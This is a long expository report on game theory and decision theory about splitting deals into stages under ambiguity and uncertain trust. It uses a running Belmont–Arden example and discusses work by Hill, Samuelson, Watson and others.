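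Caution need not grow in proportion to the size of a trade. Many firms let a manager approve spending up to a limit and send anything larger to the board. Suppose the cautious trader similarly considers probabilities up to 0.6 for trades of at most 200 and up to 0.8 for anything larger. She still refuses the full swap on even terms, because it is favorable to her only at probabilities up to 0.75. But she now accepts both equal halves, which are favorable up to 0.833 and 0.625, completing the deal in two steps.

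This rule does not strictly fit Hill's model, which requires the sets in a confidence ranking to widen gradually. A smooth version would fit and give the same answers. For example, her range could stay at 0.4 to 0.6 for trades up to 200 and then widen steadily, reaching 0.2 to 0.8 at 300.

Under the threshold rule, dividing the deal further can make it fail. With three equal parts of 125, she accepts the first two but refuses the last, because it looks good only for probabilities up to 0.583 and she considers probabilities up to 0.6 even for the smallest trade. A very small stage may therefore not offer enough benefit to meet even her lowest standard. On even terms, her last stage has to be between 150 and 200.

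Under the same rule, she would also accept a single, unstaged trade that left her with 804 in both years. A partner with risk aversion of 2 would gain from offering it, since he would keep 696, but he would keep 54 more with two even stages.

The size of each stage should depend on how the party's caution grows with size and how the benefit is spread across the deal. If caution grows in proportion to size and each further part of the deal is worth less than the one before, the first stage should be the largest and later ones should shrink. If caution stays level up to a threshold, stages just below the threshold work best.

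Belmont's case differs because every site offers the same benefit. Its directors consider chances of success as low as 0.55 when $1 million is at stake and as low as 0.4 at $20 million. If the low end of their range falls in a straight line between those two points, it stays above the break-even chance of 0.5 for stages of up to seven sites. Belmont could then accept all 20 sites in three stages of seven, seven and six, instead of 20 separate stages, as long as its directors judged each stage only by what it added.

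This advice goes against the usual practice of starting with a small trial and building up. A small first stage makes sense if it shows whether the network works or whether Arden can be trusted. But the cautious trader learns nothing between stages, so a small first trade would only delay most of her gain.

### Markets after a crash

Hill predicted that markets settle more slowly after a crash, on the assumption that a shock leaves people less confident in their beliefs. They would then consider a wider range of probabilities at any given stakes and refuse more trades. He thought this fitted anecdotal evidence about markets since the 2008 crash but knew of no empirical test.

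Hill's list of publications (2025) includes later research on eliciting people's multiple prior beliefs and an experiment on learning under ambiguity. Judging by the titles, none of the listed works tests the market prediction, although other researchers may have done so.

Slow trading after a crash would not be enough to confirm the theory, because other models also predict markets that stay where they are. *Does the Market Anticipate?* (2026) describes a market whose participants disagree about a risk. Prices there can stay close to what they would be without the risk, even though some participants know about it. If the risk is ambiguous, people who leave the status quo only for something clearly better add to the inertia. A test of Hill's explanation would have to show that large trades became harder to agree on than small ones.

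Laboratory evidence is mixed on the assumption that people become more cautious as stakes rise. Bouchouicha, Martinsson and colleagues (2017) compared people's attitudes to unknown probabilities at ordinary and high stakes. At high stakes, people were more averse to ambiguity when a gain was likely or a loss unlikely, as the theory would suggest. But they were more drawn to ambiguity when a gain was unlikely or a loss likely, which is hard to reconcile with a rule that higher stakes always require at least as much confidence.

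Chan, Charness and colleagues (2024) varied people's confidence directly by changing how long they could look at a grid whose mix of black and white squares represented the prior probability. People who looked for longer were more confident, and they gave more weight to the prior and less to new signals. In theory, this kind of confidence should not have affected their average conclusions. The experiment did not involve trade or vary the stakes, but researchers could use its method to test Hill's prediction by showing the grid to pairs of traders and then offering them swaps of different sizes. If Hill is right, a shorter look should make people refuse large swaps much more often and small ones only slightly more often.

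### Reforms that the public resists

Hill applies the same reasoning to large reforms that the public resists after a shock. He cites the fall of communism in Eastern Europe and the Latin American crises of the 1970s and 1980s. On his account, smaller reforms in the same direction might win support but stop short of the best outcome.

If public caution grows in proportion to the size of a reform, and the early changes do the most good, a government should begin with the largest step that people will accept. Equal steps could stall with much of the benefit not yet gained, as happened with the cautious trader at 75%.

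Large reforms also have many possible consequences, which may make agreement harder. *Individual and Collective Welfare in Risk Sharing with Many States* (2024) considers two people who each hold a set of prior beliefs, when there are many possible states and total wealth is the same in each. A trade can make both people clearly better off only if at least one has a small set of beliefs. If high stakes widened both sides' sets of beliefs, a government might have no clearly better bargain to propose.

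Reform is only loosely comparable to trade, however. In Hill's market, anyone who lacks a preference can keep what they have, and nobody has to accept a loss. A government can impose a reform on people who voted against it, and a reform that benefits a country on average can still leave some people worse off. They may be quite sure of their beliefs and oppose the reform because they expect to lose.

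Inertia can also arise because change itself brings a loss. *Strategic Inertia and Institutional Change*, a 2026 theoretical paper, models two players who have inherited an arrangement that both would do better to replace. Each player does best by matching the other, and each loses a fixed amount of payoff by departing from the inherited arrangement. Players tend to choose the better option but sometimes make mistakes. The larger the loss from departing, the more often they keep the old arrangement, however confident they are.

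If every reform imposed the same burden on people regardless of its size, ten small reforms would impose ten times the burden of one large reform, and a government should make all its changes together. If people lack confidence, it should divide them. If a country rejected a sweeping reform and then accepted the same changes one at a time, that would be evidence against a fixed burden. It would not prove that a lack of confidence was the reason, because voters might also have learned from the early reforms that the later ones were safe.

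## Does splitting a deal change what is at stake?

A government that cannot pass a sweeping reform in one vote may still pass it piece by piece. Its opponents can then complain that the public ended up with the reform it had rejected. Belmont's shareholders could make the same complaint about directors who refuse a network at twenty sites and then accept one site twenty times. The complaint amounts to an argument:

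1. The stages add up to the full agreement.
2. A party that foresees this faces the full stakes at the first stage.
3. The party is not confident enough to accept those stakes.
4. So it should refuse the first stage.

Belmont is not confident enough to accept the full agreement. Whether it should therefore refuse the first site depends on whether the stages together amount to the full agreement, and on what the directors commit to when they start.

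It also depends on which rule the directors follow. Under unanimity they have no preference between twenty sites and none, so reaching twenty in stages does not leave them with something they rank below what they had. Under maxmin they rank twenty sites below none, so the argument against starting is much stronger.

### When the parts do not add up

The stages add up to the full agreement only if the party accepts every one of them. Even then, the full agreement can be better or worse than the stages seem when judged one at a time.

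Suppose Arden offers Belmont, which has twenty sites, $100,000 for access to each site's shipping records. One site's records reveal little, but all twenty reveal Belmont's customers and prices. Say the total damage to Belmont is $10,000 times the square of the number of sites disclosed. The first disclosure does $10,000 of damage, leaving Belmont $90,000 ahead. If Belmont's directors judge every later request as though it were the first, they agree to all twenty, collect $2 million and suffer $4 million of damage. If they take account of what they have already disclosed, they stop after five sites, because the sixth would add $110,000 of damage.

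The directors in this example lose money because they ignore how one concession raises the cost of the next. Confidence plays no part, since nobody is uncertain. Small concessions are most dangerous when they interact like this. A party can protect itself by asking what each stage adds to all it has already given up.

### Three ways to judge the first site

In the sensor network, every site offers the same gain and the directors learn nothing between stages. They accept all twenty sites if they judge each one alone, but refuse the first if they treat it as the first of twenty instalments. Refusing would be right if signing for one site bound them to the rest.

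An exit right, which lets a party stop after a stage without penalty, changes this because the directors can plan to stop partway. If they keep count of the total they could lose, and their caution grows at the same steady rate as before, they can accept seven sites. At a total of $8 million, the low end of their range drops to about 0.495, just below break-even, so they have no preference for an eighth site and stop. They knew from the beginning that Arden would offer twenty sites, but they never faced stakes of $20 million.

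An exit right protects a party only if the party would use it. Suppose the present directors count their total exposure but expect their successors to judge each site alone. They can foresee that the successors will go on to twenty sites, even if the contract lets them stop. If the present directors want no more than seven sites, they should write that limit into the contract. If Arden won't accept a limit, they have a reason to refuse the first site, which is the argument's conclusion.

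### What an exit right is worth

An exit right is worth more when the party learns something before it must decide whether to continue. Suppose a year at the first site shows for certain whether the network works. Belmont can then build the other nineteen sites if it works and stop if it doesn't. The table gives Belmont's results in millions of dollars, ignoring the cost of the delay.

| Terms | Worst result | Average if the chance of success is 0.4 | Average if it is 0.6 |
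|---|---|---|---|
| Bound to all twenty sites from the start | −20 | −4 | +4 |
| Trial results, but no exit right | −20 | −4 | +4 |
| Exit right, but no trial results, and Belmont continues to twenty | −20 | −4 | +4 |
| Exit right and trial results | −1 | +7.4 | +11.6 |

If the directors measure stakes by the worst result, the exit right and trial results together lower the stakes of the first decision from $20 million to $1 million. If they measure stakes by the largest possible gain or loss, the stakes remain $20 million, because the plan could still gain that much. They should still accept, because the plan makes money on average whenever the chance of success is above 1 in 21, which is far below the bottom of their range.

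Real trials are less conclusive. Suppose a working network passes the trial 90% of the time and a faulty one passes 20% of the time. Belmont could build all twenty sites after a misleading pass, so its worst result is again a loss of $20 million. But the plan is still worth $4.36 million on average when the chance of success is 0.4. A pass would raise even that chance to 0.75, enough to justify the remaining sites, and a failure would lower every figure in the directors' range to one-third or less. An imperfect trial may therefore make the deal acceptable by improving the odds, even if the worst possible loss stays the same.

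A penalty for leaving reduces the value of the exit right but may not eliminate it. With the conclusive trial and a 0.4 chance of success, the plan breaks even when the penalty for Belmont is about $12.3 million. Directors who insisted on using the low end of their widest range would accept any smaller penalty.

The order of the spending matters as much as the right to leave. Suppose Belmont must first spend $18 million on a control centre that has no other use, and a test then shows whether the system works. Connecting all twenty sites costs only $2 million more, so leaving after the test saves Belmont only that $2 million. If the chance of success is 0.4, the plan loses $2.8 million on average, and the directors should refuse the first stage just as they refused the full agreement.

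Such a stage also makes it harder to stop. The directors cannot recover the $18 million, so after an inconclusive test they would compare only the remaining $2 million with the $40 million of damage that the network might prevent. They would be right to finish if the chance of success were above 1 in 20, so almost no test result would lead them to stop. When a stage cannot be undone and carries most of the cost, deciding to begin it is nearly the same as deciding to accept the whole deal.

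### Plans and later choices

The argument against starting rests on the wider principle that a party should not make a series of choices it would have rejected as a plan. Decision theorists call the formal version dynamic consistency, which requires a party's preferences between plans to match those it will have in the situations it planned for. Critics have long argued that anyone who departs from expected utility must violate dynamic consistency, at least if they also ignore possibilities that are no longer open.

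*Dynamic consistency and ambiguity* (Hill, 2020) sets out the criticism with the example of an investor looking at a company that is testing its only drug. She has good evidence that the drug has a 1 in 3 chance of a regular cure rate, but she does not know how the other 2 in 3 divides between a good rate and a bad one. She prefers a $10 million bet that pays if the rate is good or bad, which has a known 2 in 3 chance, to one that pays if it is regular or bad. She also prefers betting on regular to betting on good. Then she learns only that the rate is not bad. Both choices are now between betting on regular and betting on good, so whichever she prefers will conflict with one of her earlier preferences.

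Hill replies that the conflict arises only if she expected the company to report only whether the rate was bad. She might have thought it could also report nothing. Her earlier preferences were then plans for that case too, and she can consistently prefer one bet after one report and the other bet after a different report. Hill proves that if she did expect only a report on whether the rate was bad, dynamic consistency limits her beliefs to a form that cannot produce the original pair of preferences.

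His proofs use a fixed set of probability distributions, so they do not cover a party whose caution rises with the stakes. But his version of the principle helps identify what is odd about Belmont. Suppose that, in the case without learning, the directors measure stakes by the difference between the options. They prefer twenty sites to nineteen both before they build anything and when they reach the twentieth decision, so they never change their minds. But they do not prefer twenty sites to none, so their preferences violate transitivity, though they remain dynamically consistent.

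This defence works only for unanimity. Directors who use maxmin in the same way prefer each extra site to stopping, but also prefer no sites to all twenty. Such preference cycles can arise when stakes depend on the pair of options being compared. The directors can avoid this one by counting their total exposure or by fixing each option's stakes separately.

Looking ahead can also give a party a reason to make the first trade. A reply to *Why Not Subagents*, an essay on the forum LessWrong about agents with incomplete preferences, gives an example with pizza toppings. An agent prefers pepperoni to mushroom but has no preference between anchovy and either of them. It has mushroom and knows that it can swap mushroom for anchovy and then anchovy for pepperoni. Under what the reply calls the Caprice Rule, the agent makes at least the first swap, because it can see that this leads to pepperoni.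 A party in the same position could reasonably accept a first stage that it would have no reason to accept on its own. Looking ahead gives a party reason to refuse only if the stages lead to an outcome it ranks below the status quo.

Critics say that people who are averse to uncertainty will sometimes turn down free information. Hill argues that they do so only when accepting it would compromise other information they expected to get. For example, Belmont could reasonably decline a free trial at one site if accepting it meant giving up an independent survey of all twenty.

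### The colleague who wanted a hundred bets

In *Risk and Uncertainty* (1963), the economist Paul Samuelson described a colleague whose attitude was the opposite of Belmont's. Samuelson offered him a coin-toss bet that would win him $200 or lose him $100. The colleague refused because he would feel the loss more than the gain, but he said he would take a hundred such bets. A hundred bets would win him $5,000 on average, with more than a 99% chance of coming out ahead.

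Samuelson argued that this was a mistake for anyone who maximises expected utility. Suppose the colleague would refuse a single toss at every level of wealth he might reach during the series. After 99 tosses he would want to refuse the last one, so a hundred tosses must be worse for him than 99. The same reasoning makes 99 worse than 98, and so on down to none. A small chance of a large loss can outweigh a very large chance of winning.

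The proof also works in the other direction, so a party that maximises expected utility and refuses the full agreement must refuse at least one stage, though not necessarily the first. *Samuelson's Fallacy of Large Numbers With Decreasing Absolute Risk Aversion* (Whelan, 2024) studies people who become more willing to risk a given sum as they get richer. Whelan finds that some of them would accept one favourable bet but refuse two, and others would accept two but refuse three. In one of his examples, a person with $1,719 is just wealthy enough to be willing to accept twelve bets that each win $110 or lose $100, but would prefer to take only six.

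Whelan concludes that people cannot treat a bundle of risks as a series of separate decisions, because the bets they are committed to change how much risk they can bear from another. This is a reason for directors who are averse to large losses not to judge each site alone. It does not show that directors who lack confidence must also add up their stakes across sites, because those directors are not maximising expected utility.

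The colleague was not necessarily irrational, either. Ross's *Adding Risks* (1999) shows that accepting a long sequence of bets that are unacceptable one at a time is consistent with expected utility and quite common. Samuelson's proof requires the single bet to be unacceptable throughout the range of wealth, and he warned in a footnote that a long sequence might be worthwhile if the bet became acceptable at higher wealth. The people Whelan considers never behave like the colleague, but Ross's conditions exclude their particular kind of risk aversion.

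For a party like the colleague, staging could prevent a deal that would otherwise go ahead. He offered to take all hundred tosses, and Samuelson assumed that the colleague could not leave partway or learn anything about the coin from the early tosses. If Samuelson had proposed one toss at a time, and the colleague had judged each one alone, he would have refused the first. Someone proposing a deal therefore needs to know, before dividing it, whether the other party is more reluctant to accept a single part or the whole.

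Samuelson thought his colleague should have asked for a hundred bets of $2 against $1. Smaller bets make the curvature of a person's utility matter less, and independent tosses tend to offset one another. Belmont gets much less from this advice. If the network succeeded or failed independently at each site, with a known 0.6 chance of success, twenty sites would lose money overall only about 13% of the time, compared with 40% if all succeeded or failed together. But the directors do not know that the chance is 0.6, and spreading a deal over many sites protects a party against bad luck, not against a wrong estimate of the odds. If the chance is really 0.4, twenty independent sites lose money about 76% of the time.

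### Small requests before large ones

So far, the party has judged each stage on its own merits. A proposer might instead use the first stage to make the party more compliant. The psychologists Jonathan Freedman and Scott Fraser reported evidence of this in 1966, now known as the foot-in-the-door effect. In one experiment, a caller asked women in California a few questions about the soaps they used. A few days later, he asked whether a team of men could spend two hours in their homes listing their household products. Women who had answered the questions agreed more often than women who had received no earlier call. In another experiment, people who had agreed to a small request, such as displaying a little sign about safe driving, were more willing to have a large, ugly safe-driving sign on their lawn.

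Agreeing to a small request can make people more likely to agree to a larger one, and one common explanation is that they come to see themselves as the sort of person who helps. This effect is less dependable than the original results suggest. In the 1980s, meta-analyses of the later experiments found that it was small on average, and many of the experiments did not produce it.

Belmont's twenty acceptances can be explained without this effect. If Arden had offered the tenth site first, the directors would have accepted it for the same reason they accepted it tenth. In Freedman and Fraser's experiments, however, fewer people agreed to the large request when it came alone than when it followed a small one. This suggests a way to check a staged deal for pressure. If a party accepts a late stage only because it has already said yes to earlier ones, and the earlier ones gave it no useful information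 or practical benefit, the proposer has gained its consent through the order of the requests.

The experiments do not show that the people who agreed were worse off or later regretted it. The people in them were also asked for favours, whereas firms and governments bargain over large sums and take advice. The experiments are therefore stronger evidence that an earlier agreement can influence a later one than that it would lead a board of directors to accept a bad contract.

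### Would the party accept if it saw the whole schedule?

A workable standard for a proposer is that staging is fair if the party would still accept the next stage knowing which later stages the proposer intends, what the party will learn before each one, and what it would lose by leaving. The standard does not require the party to accept the full agreement in one decision, because that would rule out every deal that needs to be staged.

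The standard works sensibly in the cases above. Directors who see that Arden wants the shipping records for all twenty sites will sell five sets and refuse the sixth. Directors who see that the control centre takes $18 million of the $20 million will refuse to build it. Some of the women who answered questions about soap would probably have refused if the caller had mentioned the men who would come later, so he would have failed the standard with them. If Belmont's directors measure stakes by what the next site adds, they will read the schedule for all twenty sites and still sign for the first.

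The proposer has to meet the standard again at each stage, because consent to the first site is not consent to the others. Directors who count their total exposure would also sign for the first site after seeing the schedule, but they would refuse the eighth.

Directors who use maxmin and judge each site alone are harder to protect, because they could read the whole schedule, accept every stage, and finish with a network that they rank below having none. To protect them, the standard must also require that the party not prefer the status quo to the outcome its acceptances will lead to. Directors who follow unanimity already meet this condition. An adviser to directors who use maxmin should point out that their judgements of the individual sites conflict with their judgement of the whole network, and ask which they want to act on.

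The proposer often cannot list the later stages, because they depend on the results of earlier ones, but it can disclose how it will choose them. For instance, Belmont needs to know whether Arden will propose nineteen more sites after any trial or only after a successful one. This matters because, as Hill's work on dynamic consistency shows, a party can plan only for the situations it has in mind. A party that is wrong about what will follow may be consistent and still agree to something it would have refused had it known.

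The standard will sometimes block a deal that would benefit everyone. Voters who see ten planned reforms may reject the first, even if all ten together would leave everyone better off and the voters would have accepted them one by one. A government that believes this has a motive to hide the last nine. But voters who could see the schedule would dispute the government's belief that they are wrong, and hiding it prevents them from doing so. The government can instead publish all ten reforms, give the voters a real chance to stop after each, and start with those that are easily reversed.

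## Starting small to learn whether a partner is reliable

Starting small means opening a relationship at low stakes and raising them if both sides perform. A published schedule protects a party from being misled about what comes next, but it also lets an unreliable partner see when the stakes will be highest. That partner can behave well through the early stages and cheat in the largest one.

If Belmont's directors doubt Arden, staging helps them in only two ways. It lets them learn about Arden, and it gives Arden something to lose if the agreement ends now, namely the value Arden expects from the later stages (its continuation value).

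### Two partners who are unsure of each other

In *Starting small and renegotiation*, Watson (1999) studies two partners who set the stakes together, neither knowing whether the other is good or bad. His 2002 sequel, *Starting Small and Commitment*, studies the same kind of partnership. Two good partners could cooperate indefinitely if each knew the other was good. A bad partner will eventually betray the other, because one betrayal at high stakes is worth more to it than cooperating forever.

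A bad partner gains more from betrayal when the stakes are high, but has a reason to wait if it expects them to rise further. If the stakes rise quickly, bad partners therefore imitate good ones until the stakes are high. Raising the stakes slowly leads bad partners to reveal themselves while they can do little damage, but it also means that good partners spend a long time cooperating on less than they could.

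Good partners can cooperate even when they are very pessimistic about each other, because the stakes can begin as low as necessary. A betrayal then does a good partner little harm, while a long future with another good partner is still worth a lot. An equilibrium is a set of plans where neither partner would gain by changing only their own plan. The 2002 paper looks at the most efficient equilibria, where no type of either partner could do better without another type doing worse. Bad types reveal themselves quickly in these equilibria.

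### A deal in two stages

An example made up for this report, much simpler than Watson's model, shows how the size of the first stage affects what a party learns. Belmont's directors now trust the sensors but put the chance that Arden is reliable at 0.6. The whole deal is one unit in size. Belmont gains 1 per unit if Arden honours the deal and loses 2 per unit if Arden breaks it. If Arden is unreliable, it gains only by breaking the deal, and its gain is proportional to the size of the stage in which it does so. Belmont always notices a breach before the next stage, which real inspections cannot guarantee, and then ends the deal. Both firms have a discount factor of 0.9, so a gain at the second stage is worth nine-tenths of the same gain at the first.

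The full agreement is worth 0.6 × 1 − 0.4 × 2 = −0.20 to Belmont, so the directors refuse it.

Now let the first stage be a share s of the deal. An unreliable Arden can break the first stage and gain in proportion to s, or wait and break the second, which is worth 0.9(1 − s) today if Belmont is sure to go on. It breaks the first stage if

s > 0.9(1 − s), or s > 0.9/1.9 ≈ 0.47.

If half the deal is in the first stage, an unreliable Arden therefore cheats at once, and Belmont loses 2 × 0.5 = 1. If Arden is reliable, Belmont gains 0.5 now and another 0.5 later, worth 0.95 in total. The deal's expected value to Belmont is 0.6 × 0.95 − 0.4 × 1 = +0.17.

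Suppose the first stage is 30%, below the 47% line. If an unreliable Arden always honoured it, Belmont would learn nothing from seeing it honoured and would refuse the second stage for the same reason it refused the full agreement. Arden would then gain nothing by waiting. But if an unreliable Arden always broke the first stage, seeing it honoured would prove that Arden was reliable. Belmont would then be certain to go on to the second stage, so an unreliable Arden would do better by waiting.

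The equilibrium lies in between, with each side unsure what the other will do. Belmont breaks even on the second stage if the chance that Arden is reliable is 2/3, because a gain of 1 is then exactly twice as likely as a loss of 2. An unreliable Arden honours the first stage with the probability w that brings Belmont to this point:

0.6/(0.6 + 0.4w) = 2/3, so w = 0.75.

Belmont continues to the second stage with probability 0.48, which makes an unreliable Arden indifferent between cheating in the first stage and waiting until the second. The first stage goes well nine times in ten, because a reliable Arden always honours it and an unreliable one mostly does. On average, the first stage is worth 0.3 × (0.9 × 1 − 0.1 × 2) = +0.21 to Belmont, and the second adds nothing.

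| Share in the first stage | How often an unreliable Arden honours it | Chance that Arden is reliable, once it has | How often Belmont then goes on | Value to Belmont |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 75% | 0.67 | 1% | +0.007 |
| 30% | 75% | 0.67 | 48% | +0.21 |
| 47% | 75% | 0.67 | 99% | +0.33 |
| 50% | Never | 1 | Always | +0.17 |
| 75% | Never | 1 | Always | −0.02 |

A very small first stage reveals little about whether a partner is reliable, because a patient cheat would honour it and wait for the larger stage. However small the first stage is, seeing Arden honour it raises the chance that Arden is reliable only from 0.6 to 0.67. Similarly, a customer has little reason to trust a supplier with a $1 million order just because it delivered a $1,000 order on time.

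If the first stage is just over the 47% line, Belmont learns for certain whether Arden is reliable. But an unreliable Arden then breaks a stage that it would mostly have honoured just below the line, and the value of the deal falls from about 0.33 to about 0.19. Directors who want to earn as much as possible would therefore choose a first stage just under the line, while those who need to know whether Arden is reliable, perhaps because they are considering other business with it, would choose one just over. Above about 73%, the first stage puts so much at risk that the deal is no longer worth starting.

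The line depends on Arden's patience. If Arden's discount factor were 0.5 instead of 0.9, an unreliable Arden would cheat at once on any first stage larger than a third of the deal. Arden would also be less willing to wait if the deal might end for some other reason before the second stage. At the original discount factor, a 1 in 5 chance of that would lower the line to about 42% of the deal.

Belmont can even gain by giving up its right to stop. An exit right protects a party against a bad partner, but it also gives a bad partner less reason to behave well in the meantime. Suppose Belmont binds itself to start the second stage whenever Arden has honoured the first. Below the line, an unreliable Arden then always waits, so Belmont is sure to gain from the first stage. The whole deal is worth 1.18s − 0.18 to Belmont. With 30% of the deal in the first stage, that is 0.17, less than the 0.21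 Belmont gets by staying free to leave. With 47% in the first stage, it is 0.37, compared with 0.33 if Belmont stays free to leave. Belmont does better by making the promise if the first stage is between 37.5% and 47% of the deal, because the improvement in Arden's behaviour is then worth more than the risk Belmont takes on.

### More stages for less trust

Two stages are not enough if Belmont is very pessimistic about Arden. Let q be the chance Belmont initially gives to Arden being reliable. For this to rise to 2/3 after Arden honours the first stage, the overall probability that Arden honours it must be q divided by 2/3. The first stage is worth starting only if that probability is above 2/3, so q has to be above 4/9, or about 0.44.

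Adding a stage multiplies this minimum by 2/3 again, so it is 0.30 with three stages and 0.088 with six. Each stage has to be at least a ninth larger than the last, to make up for discounting and keep a cheat willing to wait. If the directors think there is only a 1 in 10 chance that Arden is reliable, they would lose 1.70 on average from the full agreement. If they instead divide it into six stages, each a ninth larger than the last, the first stage is 12.6% of the deal, and in one equilibrium the staged agreement is worth +0.035 to them.

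That value is positive but small, and most of these deals end in betrayal. Watson's partners have more to gain than Belmont because their relationship has no last stage, so two good partners can keep cooperating at full stakes once they have identified each other.

Hua and Watson (2022), in *Starting small in project choice*, work out how low the stakes must begin in a related model. A principal, such as a manager, chooses the stakes in each period, and an agent, such as a new employee, then cooperates or betrays. Only the agent's type is unknown. The type is how much the agent would gain by betraying, as a multiple of what the agent earns from cooperation per unit of time. If the discount rate is 0.1, cooperating forever at full stakes is worth 10 times those earnings, so an agent is good if the multiple is below 10 and bad if it is above 10.

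In one case that Hua and Watson solve exactly, bad agents are spread evenly over a range of temptations and a betrayal costs the principal as much as one unit of time's cooperation earns her. If q is the chance that the agent is good and r is the discount rate, the opening stakes, as a share of the maximum, are

q^(1 + r).

With a 1 in 3 chance of a good agent, the principal starts at about 30% of full stakes. With a 1 in 5 chance, she starts at about 17%. The formula gives a starting stake above zero whenever there is any chance that the agent is good. But reaching full stakes takes longer when that chance is lower. With the parameters in the example, it takes about 83 units of time at 1 in 3 and about 149 at 1 in 5.

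Hua and Watson's model also gives a rule for how fast the stakes can rise. An agent who waits a moment longer earns the proceeds of cooperation and gains from the rise in stakes, but has to put off the proceeds of betrayal. If x is an agent's gain from betraying, these exactly balance when the stakes grow at the rate

r − 1/x.

The agents with the most to gain from betrayal leave first. When r is 0.1 and the gain from betrayal, x, is 30, the stakes can grow by 6.7% per unit of time. Once only agents with an x of 12 or less remain, growth has to slow to 1.7%, because these agents find cooperation almost as good as betrayal and would put off leaving if the stakes rose faster. If there is no gap in temptation between bad and good agents, the stakes can approach a limit without ever reaching it.

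A good agent's reliability also depends on what it expects. Hua and Watson's model has another equilibrium in which the principal never trusts the agent. A good agent that expected no further business would betray the principal too, so the principal would be right not to trust it. Starting small makes cooperation possible in these models, but cooperation happens only if both sides expect it.

### When the partners can change the plan

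Partners who start small give up some profit at first, so they may not stick to the plan. Suppose Belmont and Arden put 48% of the deal in the first stage. An unreliable Arden compares 48% now with 52% later, which is worth 46.8% today, so it cheats at once. If Arden honours the first stage, both firms therefore know that it is reliable, and both would like to start the second stage immediately. But if an unreliable Arden expects this, it compares 48% with an undiscounted 52%, so it honours the first stage as a reliable firm would and cheats in the second.

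Hua and Watson illustrate the problem with an example in which 38% of agents are good and the same game has three different equilibria. In the first, all the bad agents betray in the first period. The stakes then climb slowly until the 30th period, even though all the remaining agents are good, because a faster rise would have tempted the bad agents to wait. After the first period, the principal would want to jump straight to full stakes. In the second, no bad agent betrays until the stakes reach their full level in the 30th period. The principal expects betrayal then, so when that period arrives she would rather repeat the previous one. In the third, the early stakes are lower than they need to be, and the principal could raise them without affecting anyone's decision to betray.

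Hua and Watson then rule out every plan that the principal would want to change in any of these ways. In the remaining plans, the stakes rise steadily and bad agents drop out along the way, the most tempted first. As the periods get shorter, these plans converge on a single path. Watson's 1999 paper reached a similar result for two partners who set the stakes together. A strong condition on renegotiation selects one path, on which the partners start small. Bad types reveal themselves more slowly on that path than in the efficient equilibria of the 2002 paper. A party that wants to learn quickly whether its partner is reliable therefore needs a way to commit to the slow schedule that follows, such as a contract that fixes the earliest date for each stage.

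Watson also finds that the stakes rise faster and bad types reveal themselves faster when both partners are unsure of each other than when only one is. A likely reason is that a bad partner who waits to betray may be betrayed first. This risk makes waiting less attractive, so the stakes can rise faster before waiting becomes worthwhile.

Hua and Watson assume that the principal alone decides how the stakes change. If the agent decided instead, they expect the stakes would start higher and rise at a rate that left the principal with no expected gain until every bad agent had betrayed. A clause that lets Arden propose a faster schedule could therefore be costly for Belmont, even if Belmont could refuse any stage on which it expected to lose money.

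Ghosh and Ray (2023) study markets in which a cheat can leave and start again with a partner who knows nothing about its past. Starting every new partnership slowly deters cheating, because a cheat has to go through the slow period again. But each new pair would rather skip its own slow period, and if every pair did, the deterrent would disappear. Ghosh and Ray show that doubt about a partner's patience eases this problem, because both sides then want to start slowly to protect themselves, which benefits the market as a whole.

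Venture capital, in which investors fund young firms in rounds, offers some indirect evidence. Hua and Watson's model implies that an investor should invest less at first, and take longer to bring a firm to the stock market, if outsiders find the firm's industry hard to understand. They say that empirical studies by Gompers (1995) and Tian (2011) are consistent with this. But investors also fund firms in rounds to find out whether a product works, and would do so even if every founder were honest.

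### Trying out a partner's ability

A small trial is a much better test of ability than of honesty. A factory that cannot meet the specification usually can't deliver a perfect sample, but one that plans to cheat on the larger order can.

Rauch and Watson (1999), in *Starting Small in an Unfamiliar Environment*, study how a firm in a rich country uses trials of this kind when looking for a supplier in a poorer one. They cite a 1992 survey by Mary Lou Egan and Ashoka Mody, which found that American buyers in developing countries often begin with small orders and build the relationship gradually. The buyers wanted to know whether a supplier's managers and workers could meet their requirements for price, quality and delivery.

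In Rauch and Watson's model, the buyer pays to find a supplier and then chooses among investing in the large project at once, paying for a trial, or rejecting the supplier and searching again. The buyer can also choose how thorough a trial to run, and a more thorough one is likelier to settle whether the large project will work. If a trial always settles the question, the three choices are worth

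- investing at once: pπ + (1 − p)δw − I
- trial: δ[p(π − I) + (1 − p)w] − c
- searching again: δw

Here p is the chance that the large project works, π is its payoff if it works, I is the investment, c is the cost of the trial, δ is the discount factor, and w is the value of a new search net of its cost. The trial delays the project, but it saves the investment if the project would have failed.

Suppose the project costs 100, returns 180 if it works, and works with probability 0.6. A trial costs 5, the discount factor is 0.9, and a new search is worth 75. In present value, searching again is worth 67.5, running the trial 65.2, and investing immediately 35, so the buyer should drop the supplier without a trial. If suppliers are harder to find and a new search is worth only 50, the values fall to 45, 56.2 and 26, and the buyer should run the trial.

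Rauch and Watson prove that higher search costs lead buyers to start small with at least as many suppliers. A buyer who can easily replace a doubtful supplier has little reason to test it. Trials are also more valuable for riskier projects. If two projects are equally attractive to a buyer who invests without a trial, the option of a trial is worth more for the one with the lower chance of success, larger investment and larger payoff.

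As a result, among projects that are equally attractive to start immediately, those that begin with a trial and succeed last at least as long, on average, as those that begin at full size and succeed. In the model, this is because buyers run trials for risky projects with high payoffs, and once such a project has worked, a rival supplier is less likely to offer something better. The model does not include trust. If partnerships that started small were found to last longer, we could not conclude from this alone that starting small was the cause. Hua and Watson report that the 2003 version of Rauch and Watson's study supports the case for starting small with data as well as theory.

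Rauch and Watson go on to consider suppliers who are able to do the work but may not put in the effort. A supplier makes the effort if

b ≥ x + δz,

where b is the value of keeping the relationship, x is the immediate gain from shirking and z is the value of being back on the market without a buyer. Monitoring reduces x. The buyer needs less of it if z is low, and z is low if other buyers would also make the supplier start small. For example, let b be 100. If being back on the market is worth 60 and the discount factor is 0.9, the buyer has to monitor enough to keep the gain from shirking below 46. If cautious buyers reduce the value of a new start to 40, the buyer can tolerate a gain of up to 64.

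Buyers who share news about suppliers have a similar effect, because a supplier that shirks then finds it harder to get another customer at all. Caution at the start of relationships can thus replace some inspection later, but only if many buyers are cautious. One cautious buyer among many trusting ones would still have to monitor closely, because a supplier that shirked could find a trusting buyer next.

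### Learning about a partner by giving it advice

A party can also put itself at risk by telling another the truth. Atakan, Koçkesen and Kubilay (2020), in *Starting small to communicate*, consider an adviser who knows something a decision maker does not. For example, a manufacturer that knows how strong demand is may recommend a retail price to a shop. The shop may want the price that suits demand, or it may secretly prefer a higher one. The manufacturer's messages are free to send and nobody can verify them when they are sent, so it can mislead a shop it distrusts.

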